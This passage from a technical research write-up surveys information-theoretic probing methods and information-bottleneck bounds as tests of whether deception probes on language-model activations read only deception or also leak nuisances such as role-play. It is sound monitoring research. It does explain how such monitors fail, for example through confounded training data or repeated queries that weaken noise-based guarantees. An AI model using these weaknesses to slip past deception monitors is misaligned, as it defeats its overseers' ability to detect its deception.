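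Pimentel and colleagues also derive an awkward consequence of their own approach: a perfect probe would measure a fact about language and nothing about BERT, the 2018 language model they studied. BERT computes a vector for each word from the whole sentence. By the data-processing inequality, these vectors cannot contain more information about grammar than the sentence does. They cannot contain less either if no two sentences produce the same vectors, because one could then in principle reconstruct the sentence from them.

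The same argument means that an activation from which one can reconstruct the text contains every nuisance in the text, including role-play, tone and length. No activation of this kind can be exclusive to deception, although a score computed from it could be. (The argument assumes a single fixed model. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared transcripts from two differently trained models, whose activations can differ even where the text is the same.)

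### The gain over a control function

To put their estimates in context, Pimentel and colleagues use control functions instead of control tasks. A control function c removes information from the activation and keeps only a baseline, in their case the identity of the word, while the labels stay real. They object that a control task gives each word one random label, so "love" can't be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. They also object that selectivity penalises memorisation, even though knowing a language involves a good deal of it.

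The gain is the information lost by applying the control function, I(h;C) − I(c(h);C). It equals a conditional mutual information, as three steps show:

1. By the chain rule, I(h,c(h);C) = I(c(h);C) + I(h;C|c(h)).
2. Since c(h) is a function of h, knowing both is the same as knowing h, so I(h,c(h);C) = I(h;C).
3. Subtracting I(c(h);C) from both sides gives I(h;C) − I(c(h);C) = I(h;C|c(h)).

The gain is the information the activation provides about the property beyond what the word already provides. Researchers estimate it by training one probe on the activation and another on the baseline, then subtracting the activation probe's cross-entropy from the baseline probe's.

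Pimentel and colleagues did this for eleven languages with a multilingual BERT. For each estimate they trained 50 networks with randomly chosen settings and kept the one with the best cross-entropy on validation data. They used two baselines. One was fastText, a method that gives each word a fixed vector whatever the sentence, and the other was a "one-hot" code that simply identifies the word. These are some of their part-of-speech results, in bits:

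| Language | Label entropy | Left after BERT | Left after fastText | Left after one-hot | Gain over fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 0.27 |
| Czech | 3.33 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 | −0.13 |
| Tamil | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.57 | −0.11 |

On part-of-speech labels, BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages, by at most 9% of the label entropy. On dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between two words, it beat fastText in every language, but by no more than 12%. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the word alone determines most parts of speech, which makes part-of-speech labeling a poor test of what BERT encodes.

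A true gain can't be negative, so the negative results for Turkish and Tamil must be estimation errors. Each cross-entropy is an upper bound on the true entropy, so the difference between two of them can be higher or lower than the true gain. It is negative when the BERT probe's overestimate exceeds the baseline probe's by more than the true gain. The two baselines also show estimation error. A code that identifies the word contains at least as much information as the word's fastText vector, but in English it leaves 0.64 bits of uncertainty, compared with 0.39 for fastText. The figures therefore also reflect how much a network can learn from each input with limited data.

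With role-play N as the baseline, the gain in information about the target concept C is I(h;C|N) for the activation h, or I(Z;C|N) for the probe's score Z. Shuffling labels within role-play groups tests the same quantity, so the gain has the same limitation as that control. In the earlier test set, the gain is 0.469 bits for both the score C and the score C + 0.4N, so it cannot be used to tell which one leaks.

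### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how hard it is for a probe to reach a given accuracy. In its setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she must send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a simple rule predicts the labels from the activations, she can send a short message.

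Their online code works as follows:

1. Alice and Bob agree on a type of probe, its random seed and its training procedure.
2. Alice sends the first small block of labels without compression, at log₂K bits each for K possible labels.
3. Both train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
4. Alice uses this probe to encode the next block, at a cost of −log₂(probability given to the correct label) for each label.
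5. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels.

Alice never has to send the probe's weights, because Bob can train an identical probe. The total is the description length.

Suppose each of 16 transcripts has one of two possible labels, so sending the labels uncompressed takes 16 bits. The table compares two sets of activations. For simplicity, the probe gives every correct label in a block the same probability.

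| Transcripts | Labels already sent | First set: probability | First set: bits | Second set: probability | Second set: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 3–4 | 2 | 0.60 | 1.47 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 5–8 | 4 | 0.80 | 1.29 | 0.60 | 2.95 |
| 9–16 | 8 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| Total | | | 5.35 | | 7.54 |

The probes end up equally good, but the first set of activations requires fewer training examples and has a shorter description length. Voita and Titov also use a variational code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly and uses more bits for more precise weights. It gives similar results.

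They applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech data, again with activations from ELMo. Layer 0 contains ELMo's word vectors before it takes any context into account. The accuracies are in per cent, and the online code lengths are in thousands of bits:

| Layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Code length, real | Code length, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
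| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random labels (the control task) than on real ones, but the random labels took far more bits to transmit. Across ten probe settings at this layer, accuracy was misleadingly higher on the control task in eight, while the description length was shorter for the real task in all ten. The variational code also removes neurons that a probe doesn't need. Of the 1,000 neurons in each hidden layer, it kept 33 to 75 for the real task and 137 to 481 for the control task.

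This is good evidence that description length separates a regular pattern from an arbitrary list better than accuracy does. But a nuisance that correlates with the target is a regular pattern too. If an easily read role-play cue raised the probability in the second block of the example from 0.60 to 0.75, that block would take 0.83 bits to encode instead of 1.47. A short description length may therefore mean the probe has found a simple cue that correlates with the target.

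*Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) applies the method to information about gender, and *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) applies it to Chronos, a model that forecasts time series. According to the Chronos paper, a selective probe should compress the real labels but need about as many bits for the control labels as an uncompressed message, or more. But Voita and Titov's control labels compressed by a factor of about 17 at layer 0, because words recur and a probe can memorise their labels. As with selectivity, passing this test provides little information about a probe when every input is unique.

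In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) measure a probe's accuracy and complexity separately. They train many probes on each type of representation and plot the best accuracy at each level of complexity. Their complexity measures include how well a probe can memorise shuffled labels in its training data and a norm of a linear probe's weights. With the norm as the measure, fastText and one-hot codes beat BERT on parts of speech at every level of complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. On full dependency parsing, BERT did clearly better than fastText in English. However, a probe's complexity has little to do with whether it reads only its target concept. A linear probe that reads deception and one that reads a mixture of deception and role-play each use a single direction, and their weights can have the same norm.

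### Usable information and conditional probing

An encrypted message contains the same information as its plain text, but a reader without the key can't use it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a set V of allowed predictors, such as all linear classifiers. The uncertainty H_V(C|h) is the lowest cross-entropy that any predictor in V can reach from the activation, and H_V(C) is the lowest it can reach without it. The usable information is the difference:

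I_V(h→C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C|h).

If V contains every possible function, usable information is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller set, processing can create usable information, as decryption does. This explains why a simple probe can extract more information from BERT's vectors than from the sentence itself, even though the vectors contain no more information. Xu and colleagues also prove that one can estimate usable information reliably when V is simple enough, whereas mutual information between high-dimensional vectors is hard to estimate.

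The amount of training data can also limit what a probe extracts. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) measures the information available to a learner who has seen a given number of examples. This measure can be negative when there is very little data. In that case, a learner with BERT's vectors overfitted and predicted worse than one that used only the label frequencies. Under certain technical conditions, the measure converges to usable information as the amount of data grows without limit.

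*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) extends usable information to measure what an activation adds to a baseline. The usual method, baselined probing, compares a probe on the activation with a probe on the baseline, which can give the wrong answer. For example, if the baseline is the word itself, an activation might encode part of speech only when the word leaves it ambiguous. Few words are ambiguous, so a probe on this activation would do worse than one on the word, even though the activation supplies exactly the information the word lacks.

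Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes. One receives B together with h, and the other receives B with zeros in place of h. The difference between their cross-entropies estimates

I_V(h→C|B) = H_V(C|B) − H_V(C|B,h).

Hewitt and colleagues point out that Pimentel and colleagues' gain is baselined probing in practice, because each of its probes receives only one input. This makes no difference for a perfect probe, which could work out the word from the activation, but a linear probe may be unable to do so.

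Their experiments on ELMo used linear probes, with layer 0 as the baseline. The results are in bits:

| Property | Baselined, layer 1 | Baselined, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entity | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

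For parts of speech, conditioning on the word vectors halved the gap between the layers. Much of the apparent loss at layer 2 was thus information that layer 0 already supplied, which supports Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that word identity had distorted the comparison. In RoBERTa, a twelve-layer relative of BERT, part-of-speech information beyond the word also persisted into deeper layers than baselined probing had suggested. (In theory the conditional figure can't be lower than the baselined one, so the 0.17 for sentiment at layer 1 must reflect estimation error.)

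*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) replaces the baseline layer with a declared set of information, chosen to suit the research question, as a floor for the probe's score. The ceiling is how well the full input can predict the property. For a deception probe, the floor could be an annotation of role-play, tone and length. Positive conditional information would then mean that the activation adds something usable about deception beyond all three. An evaluator can test a finished probe in the same way by using its score instead of the activation.

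Like a matched control, the test cannot show that a probe reads the target if the nuisance determines the target. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) analyses truth probes trained on contexts where the model should answer truthfully. In every training example, the true answer is also the answer the task prescribes, so the probe's information about the true answer, conditional on the prescribed answer, is zero.

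The same paper shows why even a large amount of information about the target can mislead. In its deceptive contexts with two possible answers, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the true one. Mutual information is the same whether high scores mean true or false, so a score that tracked the prescribed answer perfectly would carry full information about the truth in those contexts, even though its AUROC as a truth detector would be 0.

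Recent work on large language models often still compares separate probes. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trains probes on Llama 3.1 8B to predict which capabilities a query requires, then tests them on 220 queries with misleading surface cues. The probes were right on the targeted aspect of the query in 79% of cases. Two baseline classifiers, one using short word sequences and the other using general-purpose sentence vectors, were each right in about 62%. This is reasonable evidence that the probes use more than the cues the baselines detect, but those cues may still influence the probes' predictions, including some of the 21% that were wrong.

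### Exchanging target and nuisance

Conditional probing becomes a test of leakage if the target and the nuisance change places. The evaluator trains one classifier to predict role-play from the deception label alone and another to predict it from the label and the probe's score. The difference between their cross-entropies estimates

I_V(Z→N|C) = H_V(N|C) − H_V(N|C,Z).

On the test set with 90% agreement, logistic regression is enough to recover the leakage calculated earlier, which is zero for C and nonzero for C + 0.4N. Unlike the gain, this test distinguishes the two scores.

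But a result of zero holds only for the predictors in V. Suppose half of the honest transcripts contain role-play. Those transcripts all score 0, and the other honest transcripts score −1 or 1 equally often. Logistic regression on the score extracts no information about role-play in these transcripts, because the average score is 0 in both groups. A classifier that uses the absolute value of the score identifies role-play every time.

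Xu and colleagues found a similar problem in fairness research, where developers train a network's features to hide an attribute such as race or gender from an adversary trained to predict it. They trained features against one family of neural networks and then used other families to predict the attribute from those features. On three standard data sets, the features hid the attribute well from the family used in training, but other families usually extracted more information about it.

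Cross-entropy gives a lower bound on information, which is enough to show that an activation contains at least 0.7 bits about deception or that a score leaks information about the nuisance. But a certificate requires an upper bound on leakage, and a poorly trained classifier will underestimate leakage. Pimentel and colleagues' advice to use the best-performing probe is therefore sound for the classifier that searches for the nuisance, even though it can make the monitor itself worse.

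## The information bottleneck as a test of minimality

A certificate needs an upper limit on leakage. The surplus I(Z;X|C), the information that a probe's score Z contains about the text X beyond the target concept C, would provide that limit if we could estimate it. Research on the information bottleneck provides an upper bound on this surplus. However, the bound also rises when a probe reads the right concept imprecisely. On confounded data, the bound can be lower for a probe that reads mostly the nuisance variable than for one that reads only the target.

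### The bottleneck objective

The information bottleneck compresses a signal while keeping its information about a second variable. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed it in *The information bottleneck method* (1999) because the standard theory of lossy compression requires someone to specify in advance how much each kind of distortion matters. This is hard for speech, because nobody knows exactly which components of the sound matter to a listener. In their method, the second variable determines what is relevant. For example, it could be the words for speech recognition or the speaker's identity for speaker identification.

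For a probe, the signal is the text X, the relevant variable is the target C, and the compressed version is the score Z. The method looks for the rule p(z|x), the probability of each score given each text, that minimises

I(Z;X) − β I(Z;C).

The first term penalizes keeping information about the text, and the second rewards keeping information about the target. The number β sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. At β = 0, the best rule gives every text the same score, and the best score becomes more detailed as β grows.

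In *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) applied the information bottleneck objective to the layers of neural networks. They described the ideal layer as a minimal sufficient statistic, the simplest function of the input that keeps all of its information about the label. Exact minimal sufficient statistics exist only for special distributions (*Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, 2022). For other distributions, the bottleneck objective is used to seek an approximation.

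### Separating the target from the surplus

The first term, I(Z;X), includes information about the target, which a probe is supposed to have. The earlier formula that separates this from the surplus follows in three steps:

1. Apply the chain rule for mutual information in both orders: I(Z;X,C) = I(Z;X) + I(Z;C|X) = I(Z;C) + I(Z;X|C).
2. The probe computes Z from the text without access to the label, so Z depends on C only through X, and I(Z;C|X) = 0.
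3. Therefore I(Z;X) = I(Z;C) + I(Z;X|C).

Step 2 requires X to include everything that affects the activation. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' comparison of two differently trained models, X must include which model produced the activation. If a system prompt determines the label, X must include the prompt as well as the response.

In the earlier test set, where role-play and deception agree in 90% of transcripts, a score that copies the deception label and a score that copies the role-play label each contain 1 bit about the text. All of the deception score's bit is about the target, while the role-play score has 0.531 bits about the target and 0.469 bits of surplus. A limit on I(Z;X) would not distinguish the two scores, so a purity test needs to measure the surplus.

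Substituting the decomposition into the objective gives

I(Z;X|C) − (β − 1) I(Z;C).

At β = 5, one more bit about the target therefore compensates for up to four bits of surplus. A low value of the objective doesn't certify a probe, because the surplus can still be large. Kirsch, Lyle and Gal (2020), in *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks*, rewrite the objective equivalently as the remaining uncertainty about the label plus 1/(β − 1) times the surplus. Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, also replaces I(Z;X) with the surplus, and notes that this lets us measure excess information in absolute terms, because the ideal surplus is always zero. The ideal value of I(Z;X) depends on how much the text reveals about the label.

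The rewritten objective also explains why, as *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (2018) shows, varying β doesn't produce intermediate compromises between compression and prediction when the text fully determines the label. In that case, an exact copy of the label has no surplus and the most target information possible, so it is optimal for every β above 1. For every β below 1, a constant score is optimal.

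### An upper bound on the surplus

The surplus is the average of log[p(z|x)/p(z|c)], which compares the distribution of scores for a particular text with the distribution for its whole class. The evaluator knows p(z|x), because it describes how the probe works, but doesn't know p(z|c), which depends on all the texts in the class. The solution is to replace p(z|c) with a chosen reference distribution q(z|c). Multiplying and dividing by q inside the logarithm gives

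I(Z;X|C) = average KL(p(z|x)‖q(z|c)) − average KL(p(z|c)‖q(z|c)).

The first average is over texts and their labels, and the second is over labels. Moving the second term to the other side gives

average KL(p(z|x)‖q(z|c)) = I(Z;X|C) + average KL(p(z|c)‖q(z|c)).

The last term is the error from using the wrong reference. It is never negative, so the quantity on the left is at least as large as the surplus. If the quantity on the left averages 0.1 nats over the whole population of texts, then no nuisance in the text, named or unnamed, can account for more than 0.1 nats of leakage on that population. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) A test set gives only an estimate of this average, which needs its own margin of error.

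Almudévar and colleagues use this bound to train networks in which each component should contain only one concept. The earlier *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (2016) compares p(z|x) with a single reference r(z) for all classes, which bounds I(Z;X) as a whole. Fischer introduced a separate reference for each class, and *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that a shared reference gives a looser bound on the surplus.

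Using a single reference for both classes, instead of one for each, can make the bound much looser. Suppose a score is 3 for every deceptive text and −3 for every honest one, plus normally distributed noise with variance 1. Its surplus is zero, and references centred on 3 and −3 give a bound of zero. The best single normal reference, centred on 0 with variance 10, gives a bound of 1.15 nats.

### The bound for a score with Gaussian noise

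To apply the bound, Almudévar and colleagues assume that the score is a fixed function of the text plus normal noise, Z = f(x) + noise, with noise variance σ². The reference for each class is a normal distribution with the same variance and mean m_c. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with equal variance is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ², so the bound becomes

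average (f(x) − m_c)² / (2σ²), in nats.

The bound is the average squared deviation of the scores within each class, divided by twice the noise variance σ². If the average squared deviation is 0.25 and σ² = 1, the bound is 0.125 nats. Almudévar and colleagues set m_c to 3 for texts with the concept and −3 for texts without it, and use a noise variance of 1.

For an existing probe, an evaluator should estimate the class means from separate data. If a reference mean is wrong by d, the bound for that class rises by d²/(2σ²), even though the score contains no more information.

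The bound is close to the true surplus when the deviations are small compared with the noise. If the deviations in the example are normally distributed, the surplus is ½ ln(1 + 0.25/1) = 0.112 nats. Kirsch and colleagues bound the entropy of the score within a class by that of a normal distribution with the same variance. Subtracting the entropy of the noise from this bound gives a tighter bound on the surplus, ½ ln(1 + v/σ²), where v is the variance of the noise-free scores within the class, whatever the shape of their distribution.

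A small number of nats can still allow serious leakage. Suppose half of the honest transcripts contain role-play and the surplus among honest transcripts is at most b nats. Pinsker's inequality, a standard limit on how far two distributions with a given KL divergence can differ, then implies that the false-alarm rates with and without role-play differ by at most √(2b). For b = 0.125, the limit is 50 percentage points. To guarantee a difference of at most one point, b would have to be 0.00005 nats. At σ² = 1, honest transcripts' scores could then have a standard deviation of only 0.01 before noise.

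### Errors count as surplus

The bound has several weaknesses as a test of purity, which the following worked calculations illustrate. They are constructed examples, not published measurements.

Consider a probe that makes yes-or-no decisions and gets 5% of deceptive texts and 5% of honest texts wrong. The same text always receives the same decision, so the surplus is the entropy of the decision within a class:

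−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 = 0.286 bits.

The surplus depends only on how often the probe is wrong. One probe might fail on the 5% of texts in each class that contain legal terminology, and another on 5% that have nothing recognisable in common. Both have a surplus of 0.286 bits, although only the first has an obvious nuisance variable.

Exact minimality therefore requires a decision whose errors, if any, are unrelated to the text. Reversing a perfect decision at random in 5% of cases again gives a 5% error rate, but the surplus is zero. The only reason for a monitor's operator to prefer random errors is that an adversary couldn't learn which texts escape detection.

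Uncertain labels have the same effect. Fischer observes that a representation can keep all the information about the label and have no surplus only if the input fully determines the label. Suppose the best guess from the text matches the label in 95% of cases, and the other 5% are random labelling mistakes. The ideal probe reports the best guess, but its surplus relative to the recorded label is again 0.286 bits. An evaluator can't tell from this number whether the probe or the labels are at fault.

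### A score without noise has no useful value

A linear probe's score is normally continuous and noise-free, so its surplus, the information it carries about the input beyond the concept label, is not a useful quantity. In *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Amjad and Geiger (2018) prove that, with common activation functions, the information between a continuous input and a hidden layer is infinite for almost every choice of weights. The layer can encode the input to unlimited precision, and conditioning on a yes-or-no label removes at most one bit, so the surplus is still infinite.

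Text is discrete, so the surplus is finite for a finite set of texts, but it is still uninformative. If a test set contains 1,000 deceptive and 1,000 honest transcripts and every transcript has a different score, each score identifies one transcript. The surplus is then log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, regardless of what the probe reads.

Without noise, mutual information also doesn't depend on the size of an effect. The scores C + 0.4N and C + 0.0001N have the same surplus of 0.469 bits in the earlier test set, because the exact value of either score reveals the nuisance. Amjad and Geiger note that, more generally, mutual information stays the same under any one-to-one transformation of a representation, so a low bottleneck value doesn't imply that the representation is robust or easy to classify.

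Kirsch and colleagues describe how, without noise, the entropy H(Z|C) of a continuous score can be lowered by shrinking the scores. This entropy has no lower limit, and multiplying every score by 0.001 reduces it by 6.9 nats without changing the ranking of texts. In a small experiment, they reduced the entropy of a noise-free layer without affecting its training error, until the numbers became too small for the computer to represent accurately. When they added noise, lowering the entropy towards the level of the noise increased the error.

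Adding noise solves these problems, but the result then depends on the noise variance σ². With a squared deviation of 0.25, the bound is 0.125 nats at σ² = 1, 12.5 nats at σ² = 0.01 and 0.00125 nats at σ² = 100. Rescaling the scores has the same effect as changing the noise, so a certificate has to give both the noise variance and the distance between the class means.

Adding noise lowers the bound but makes the probe a worse monitor. Suppose a perfect probe gives scores of 1 and −1, and σ² = 1. With a threshold of 0, the noise makes 16% of its decisions wrong. With scores of 3 and −3, as in Almudévar and colleagues' set-up, only 0.13% are wrong. But tripling the scores of an imperfect probe also triples its deviations, so a squared deviation of 0.25 becomes 2.25 and the bound rises from 0.125 to 1.125 nats.

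The noise also has to be present when the monitor is in use. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) studies networks that normally operate with Gaussian noise in every hidden layer. An ordinary language model has no such noise, so a probe's operator would have to add it to each score before the score is used. If the evaluator adds noise only to calculate the bound, the bound doesn't apply to the noise-free score that the operator sees. The bound also fails if someone can query the monitor repeatedly about the same transcript, because averaging 100 scores with independent noise reduces the noise variance to σ²/100, which raises a bound of 0.125 nats to 12.5.

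An alternative is to round the score or release only the decision. Amjad and Geiger include a decision rule among their remedies. A yes-or-no decision has a surplus of at most 1 bit, even without added noise, but its errors still count toward the surplus, as the earlier calculation shows.

### Degrees of the concept count as surplus

A label that is too coarse for the concept also adds to the surplus. Suppose a score depends only on deception, and is −3 for honest texts and 2, 3 or 4 for minor, moderate and serious lies, which are equally common. If half of all texts are deceptive, the average squared deviation from the means of the honest and deceptive classes is 1/3, and the bound at σ² = 1 is 0.167 nats.

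Severity labels would solve this problem, because the references could be centred on 2, 3 and 4 and the bound would be zero. Almudévar and colleagues allow for graded concepts by making the mean of the reference proportional to the value of a continuous concept. But annotators must then grade deception consistently, and any differences in degree that they miss remain part of the surplus.

### A confounded probe can have the lower bound

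Errors, noise and coarse labels can make a pure probe look impure. More seriously, the less pure of two probes can have the lower bound.

Let the target C and the nuisance N each be −1 or 1, with both values equally common, and let them agree in 90% of transcripts. The activation consists of two numbers:

h = (C + e, N),

where e is a normally distributed error with variance 1 that is independent of C and N. The activation therefore contains a noisy reading of deception and an exact reading of role-play. The error e stands for features of the text that make lies look more or less like lies, so it is part of what X determines.

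A linear probe computes f = w₁(C + e) + w₂N, where the noise e has variance σ² = 1. Within each class, N has mean 0.8C and variance 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so the score has mean C(w₁ + 0.8w₂) and variance w₁² + 0.36w₂². To compare probes on the same scale, we fix the class means at 1 and −1, which requires w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 1.

A probe that reads only the first coordinate has weights (1, 0), a variance of 1 and a bound of 0.5 nats. The weights that minimise the bound follow from a short calculation:

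1. Minimise w₁² + 0.36w₂² subject to w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 1.
2. At the minimum, the derivatives 2w₁ and 0.72w₂ must be in the same ratio as the coefficients 1 and 0.8 in the constraint. This gives w₂ = (0.8/0.36)w₁ = 2.22w₁.
3. Substituting this into the constraint gives w₁ = 0.36 and w₂ = 0.8.
4. The variance is 0.36² + 0.36 × 0.8² = 0.36, and the bound is 0.18 nats.

The bound-minimising probe therefore reads mostly role-play. The table also includes a probe that reads only role-play. The last two columns give the actual surplus and how much of it is leakage about role-play. All three information columns are in nats.

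| Probe | Weights | Variance within class | Bound | Surplus I(Z;X\|C) | Leakage I(Z;N\|C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Bound-minimising | (0.36, 0.8) | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Nuisance only | (0, 1.25) | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The target-only probe is the only one of the three without leakage, but it has the highest bound and so does worst on this test. Even the probe that ignores the deception reading does better. A looser or tighter bound or a different amount of noise wouldn't change this, because the target-only probe also has the largest actual surplus at every noise level.

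With no added noise and a threshold of 0, the bound-minimising probe flags 89% of honest role-play transcripts, while the target-only probe flags 16%. The bound-minimising probe still has higher overall accuracy (91% against 84%) because honest role-play is rare in these data.

The surplus has two parts in this example: I(Z;X|C) = I(Z;N|C) + I(Z;X|C,N). The first is leakage about role-play, and the second is all other information the score carries about the text, which here comes from the error e. Because the test counts both equally, a probe can lower the total by relying on role-play if this replaces a large amount of random variation with a smaller amount of systematic bias. The surplus is still an upper bound on each probe's leakage, but a probe with a smaller surplus doesn't necessarily leak less.

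Training for accuracy can also cause leakage, as in the example from Hardt and colleagues, but in this case minimising the bound makes it worse. The most accurate classifier adds up the evidence from the two coordinates, which gives role-play about 1.1 times the weight of the deception reading. The bound-minimising probe gives it 2.2 times. So in these data, neither term of an objective that rewards accuracy and penalises the bound counteracts the correlated nuisance.

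### The minimiser is Fisher's linear discriminant

The result follows from a general property of the bound. Suppose that an activation has class means μ and −μ, after subtracting their midpoint, and the same covariance matrix Σ within each class. For a linear score with weights w, fixing the class means at 1 and −1 requires w·μ = 1, and the bound is wᵀΣw/(2σ²). The minimum is at

w = Σ⁻¹μ / (μᵀΣ⁻¹μ).

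This is the direction of Fisher's linear discriminant, a classification method from the 1930s that maximises the separation between the class means relative to the variation within each class, (w·μ)²/(wᵀΣw). Minimising the denominator with the numerator fixed at 1 is an equivalent problem. In the example, μ = (1, 0.8) and Σ has 1 and 0.36 on its diagonal, which again gives weights of 0.36 and 0.8. Fisher's discriminant often classifies well, but it uses any feature that differs between the classes and varies little within them, including a nuisance.

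*The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) reviews a result with the same structure for the case where the input and the relevant variable are jointly Gaussian. The optimal representation is then a noisy linear projection of the input. As β increases, the projection adds directions, starting with those that keep the smallest share of their variance once the relevant variable is known. Without added noise, this share is 50% for the target-only probe in the table, 26% for the bound-minimising probe and 36% for the nuisance-only probe. The theorem doesn't cover a target with two values, but ranking the three probes by this share gives the same order as the bound.

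For a general correlation ρ between target and nuisance, and a variance v for the error in the deception reading, the ratio of the optimal weights is

w₂/w₁ = vρ/(1 − ρ²).

With v = 1, the ratio is 0.21 at 60% agreement, 2.22 at 90% (where ρ is 0.8), and about 25 at 99%. A more precise reading of the target lowers the ratio. At 90% agreement, it falls to 0.02 when v = 0.01. The bound is therefore most misleading when the activation contains only weak evidence about the target and a correlated nuisance is easy to read.

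In heavily confounded data, even a very low bound does not show that a probe reads only its target concept. The nuisance-only probe, which reads only role-play, has a bound of 0.021 nats at 99% agreement and zero at perfect agreement.

### Balanced data repair the comparison

If target and nuisance are uncorrelated, ρ and the optimal weight on the nuisance are both zero. For a probe with w₁ = 1, the bound is then (1 + w₂²)/2, so any nonzero weight on role-play raises it. On balanced data, the target-only probe still has a bound of 0.5 nats. The probe with weights (0.36, 0.8) now has class means of 0.36 and −0.36, and rescaling it to move those means to 1 and −1 gives a bound of 2.97 nats. The nuisance-only probe gives both classes the same average score, so no rescaling can separate their means.

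The optimal weight on the nuisance coordinate can be nonzero even on balanced data if the target reading contains the nuisance. Suppose the first coordinate is C + 0.5N + e and the second is still N. The bound-minimising weights are (1, −0.5), which subtract the nuisance and leave a score of C + e. An evaluator should therefore check how the score depends on role-play rather than whether a particular weight is zero.

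To balance a data set, however, researchers have to name the nuisance and then either label it or write texts in which it varies independently of the target. This removes much of the bound's advantage, which was that it covers nuisances nobody has named. For example, if role-play is equally common among lies and honest answers in a set of transcripts, the lies may still be longer, and the bound-minimising probe would then use length.

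## Experiments with models trained under an information bottleneck

The calculations above predict that a penalty on the surplus will remove a nuisance if the target is easy to read and varies independently of the nuisance, but may fail otherwise. Almudévar and colleagues trained image classifiers with such a penalty and measured how much information about nuisances remained. The penalty removed nearly all of this information on rendered images of simple objects, but almost none on small photographs.

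### How a component comes to carry more than its concept

The classifiers were concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. They classify an image in two stages. An encoder turns the image into components, one for each concept on a fixed list, such as whether a bird has red wings. A task head then predicts the species from the components alone. Training pushes each component to predict its own concept and all the components together to predict the species. People can inspect the concept predictions behind a classification and correct any that are wrong.

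This training doesn't limit a component to its own concept. Suppose two red-winged species differ only in beak shape, which isn't on the list. The model can still tell them apart if the red-wing component is 3.0 for one species and 3.5 for the other. Both values correctly indicate red wings, but the component also carries beak shape, just as the earlier score C + 0.4N carries role-play. A component can carry another concept from the list in the same way.

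To prevent this, Almudévar and colleagues use the upper bound on the surplus described earlier as a penalty. The penalty pulls each component towards a fixed value for its concept, and an adjustable weight γ sets the penalty's strength. They call the resulting networks minimal concept bottleneck models.

### Concepts, nuisances and the Uncertainty Reduction Ratio

The experiments used five data sets. In each one, some labelled properties served as concepts. The researchers withheld others from training so that they could serve as nuisances:

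| Data set | Task | Concepts | Nuisances related to the task | Unrelated nuisances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | Object shape | Object colour and size, camera height, background colour | Horizontal axis | Vertical axis |
| Shapes3D | Object shape | Object colour and scale | Floor colour, wall colour | Orientation |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 kinds of object | 64 attributes | 79 other attributes | None |
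| CUB | 200 bird species | Attributes from 12 random groups | Attributes from 15 other groups | None |
| AwA2 | 50 kinds of animal | 20 attributes | 65 other attributes | None |

MPI3D and Shapes3D are synthetic image datasets. Almudévar and colleagues filtered the images in both so that the concepts and the task-related nuisances together determined the object's shape, but the concepts alone did not. For CIFAR-10, a language model proposed the attributes, and CLIP, a model that compares images with text, labelled them.

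The Uncertainty Reduction Ratio measures how much the components reveal about a nuisance N once all the concepts are known:

1. Train a network to predict N from the true values of all the concepts. Its cross-entropy is an estimate of H(N|C).
2. Train a second network to predict N from the concepts and all the components together. Its cross-entropy is an estimate of H(N|C,Z).
3. Subtract the second estimate from the first and divide by H(N).
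4. Average the result over the nuisances.

For the task-related nuisances, the ratios were as follows, in per cent:

| Model | MPI3D | Shapes3D | CIFAR-10 | CUB | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network without concepts | 35.0 | 45.5 | 19.8 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Standard concept bottleneck | 28.1 | 18.1 | 18.5 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| Minimal, weak penalty | 10.7 | 2.5 | 18.0 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Minimal, medium penalty | 6.7 | 0.2 | 18.1 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
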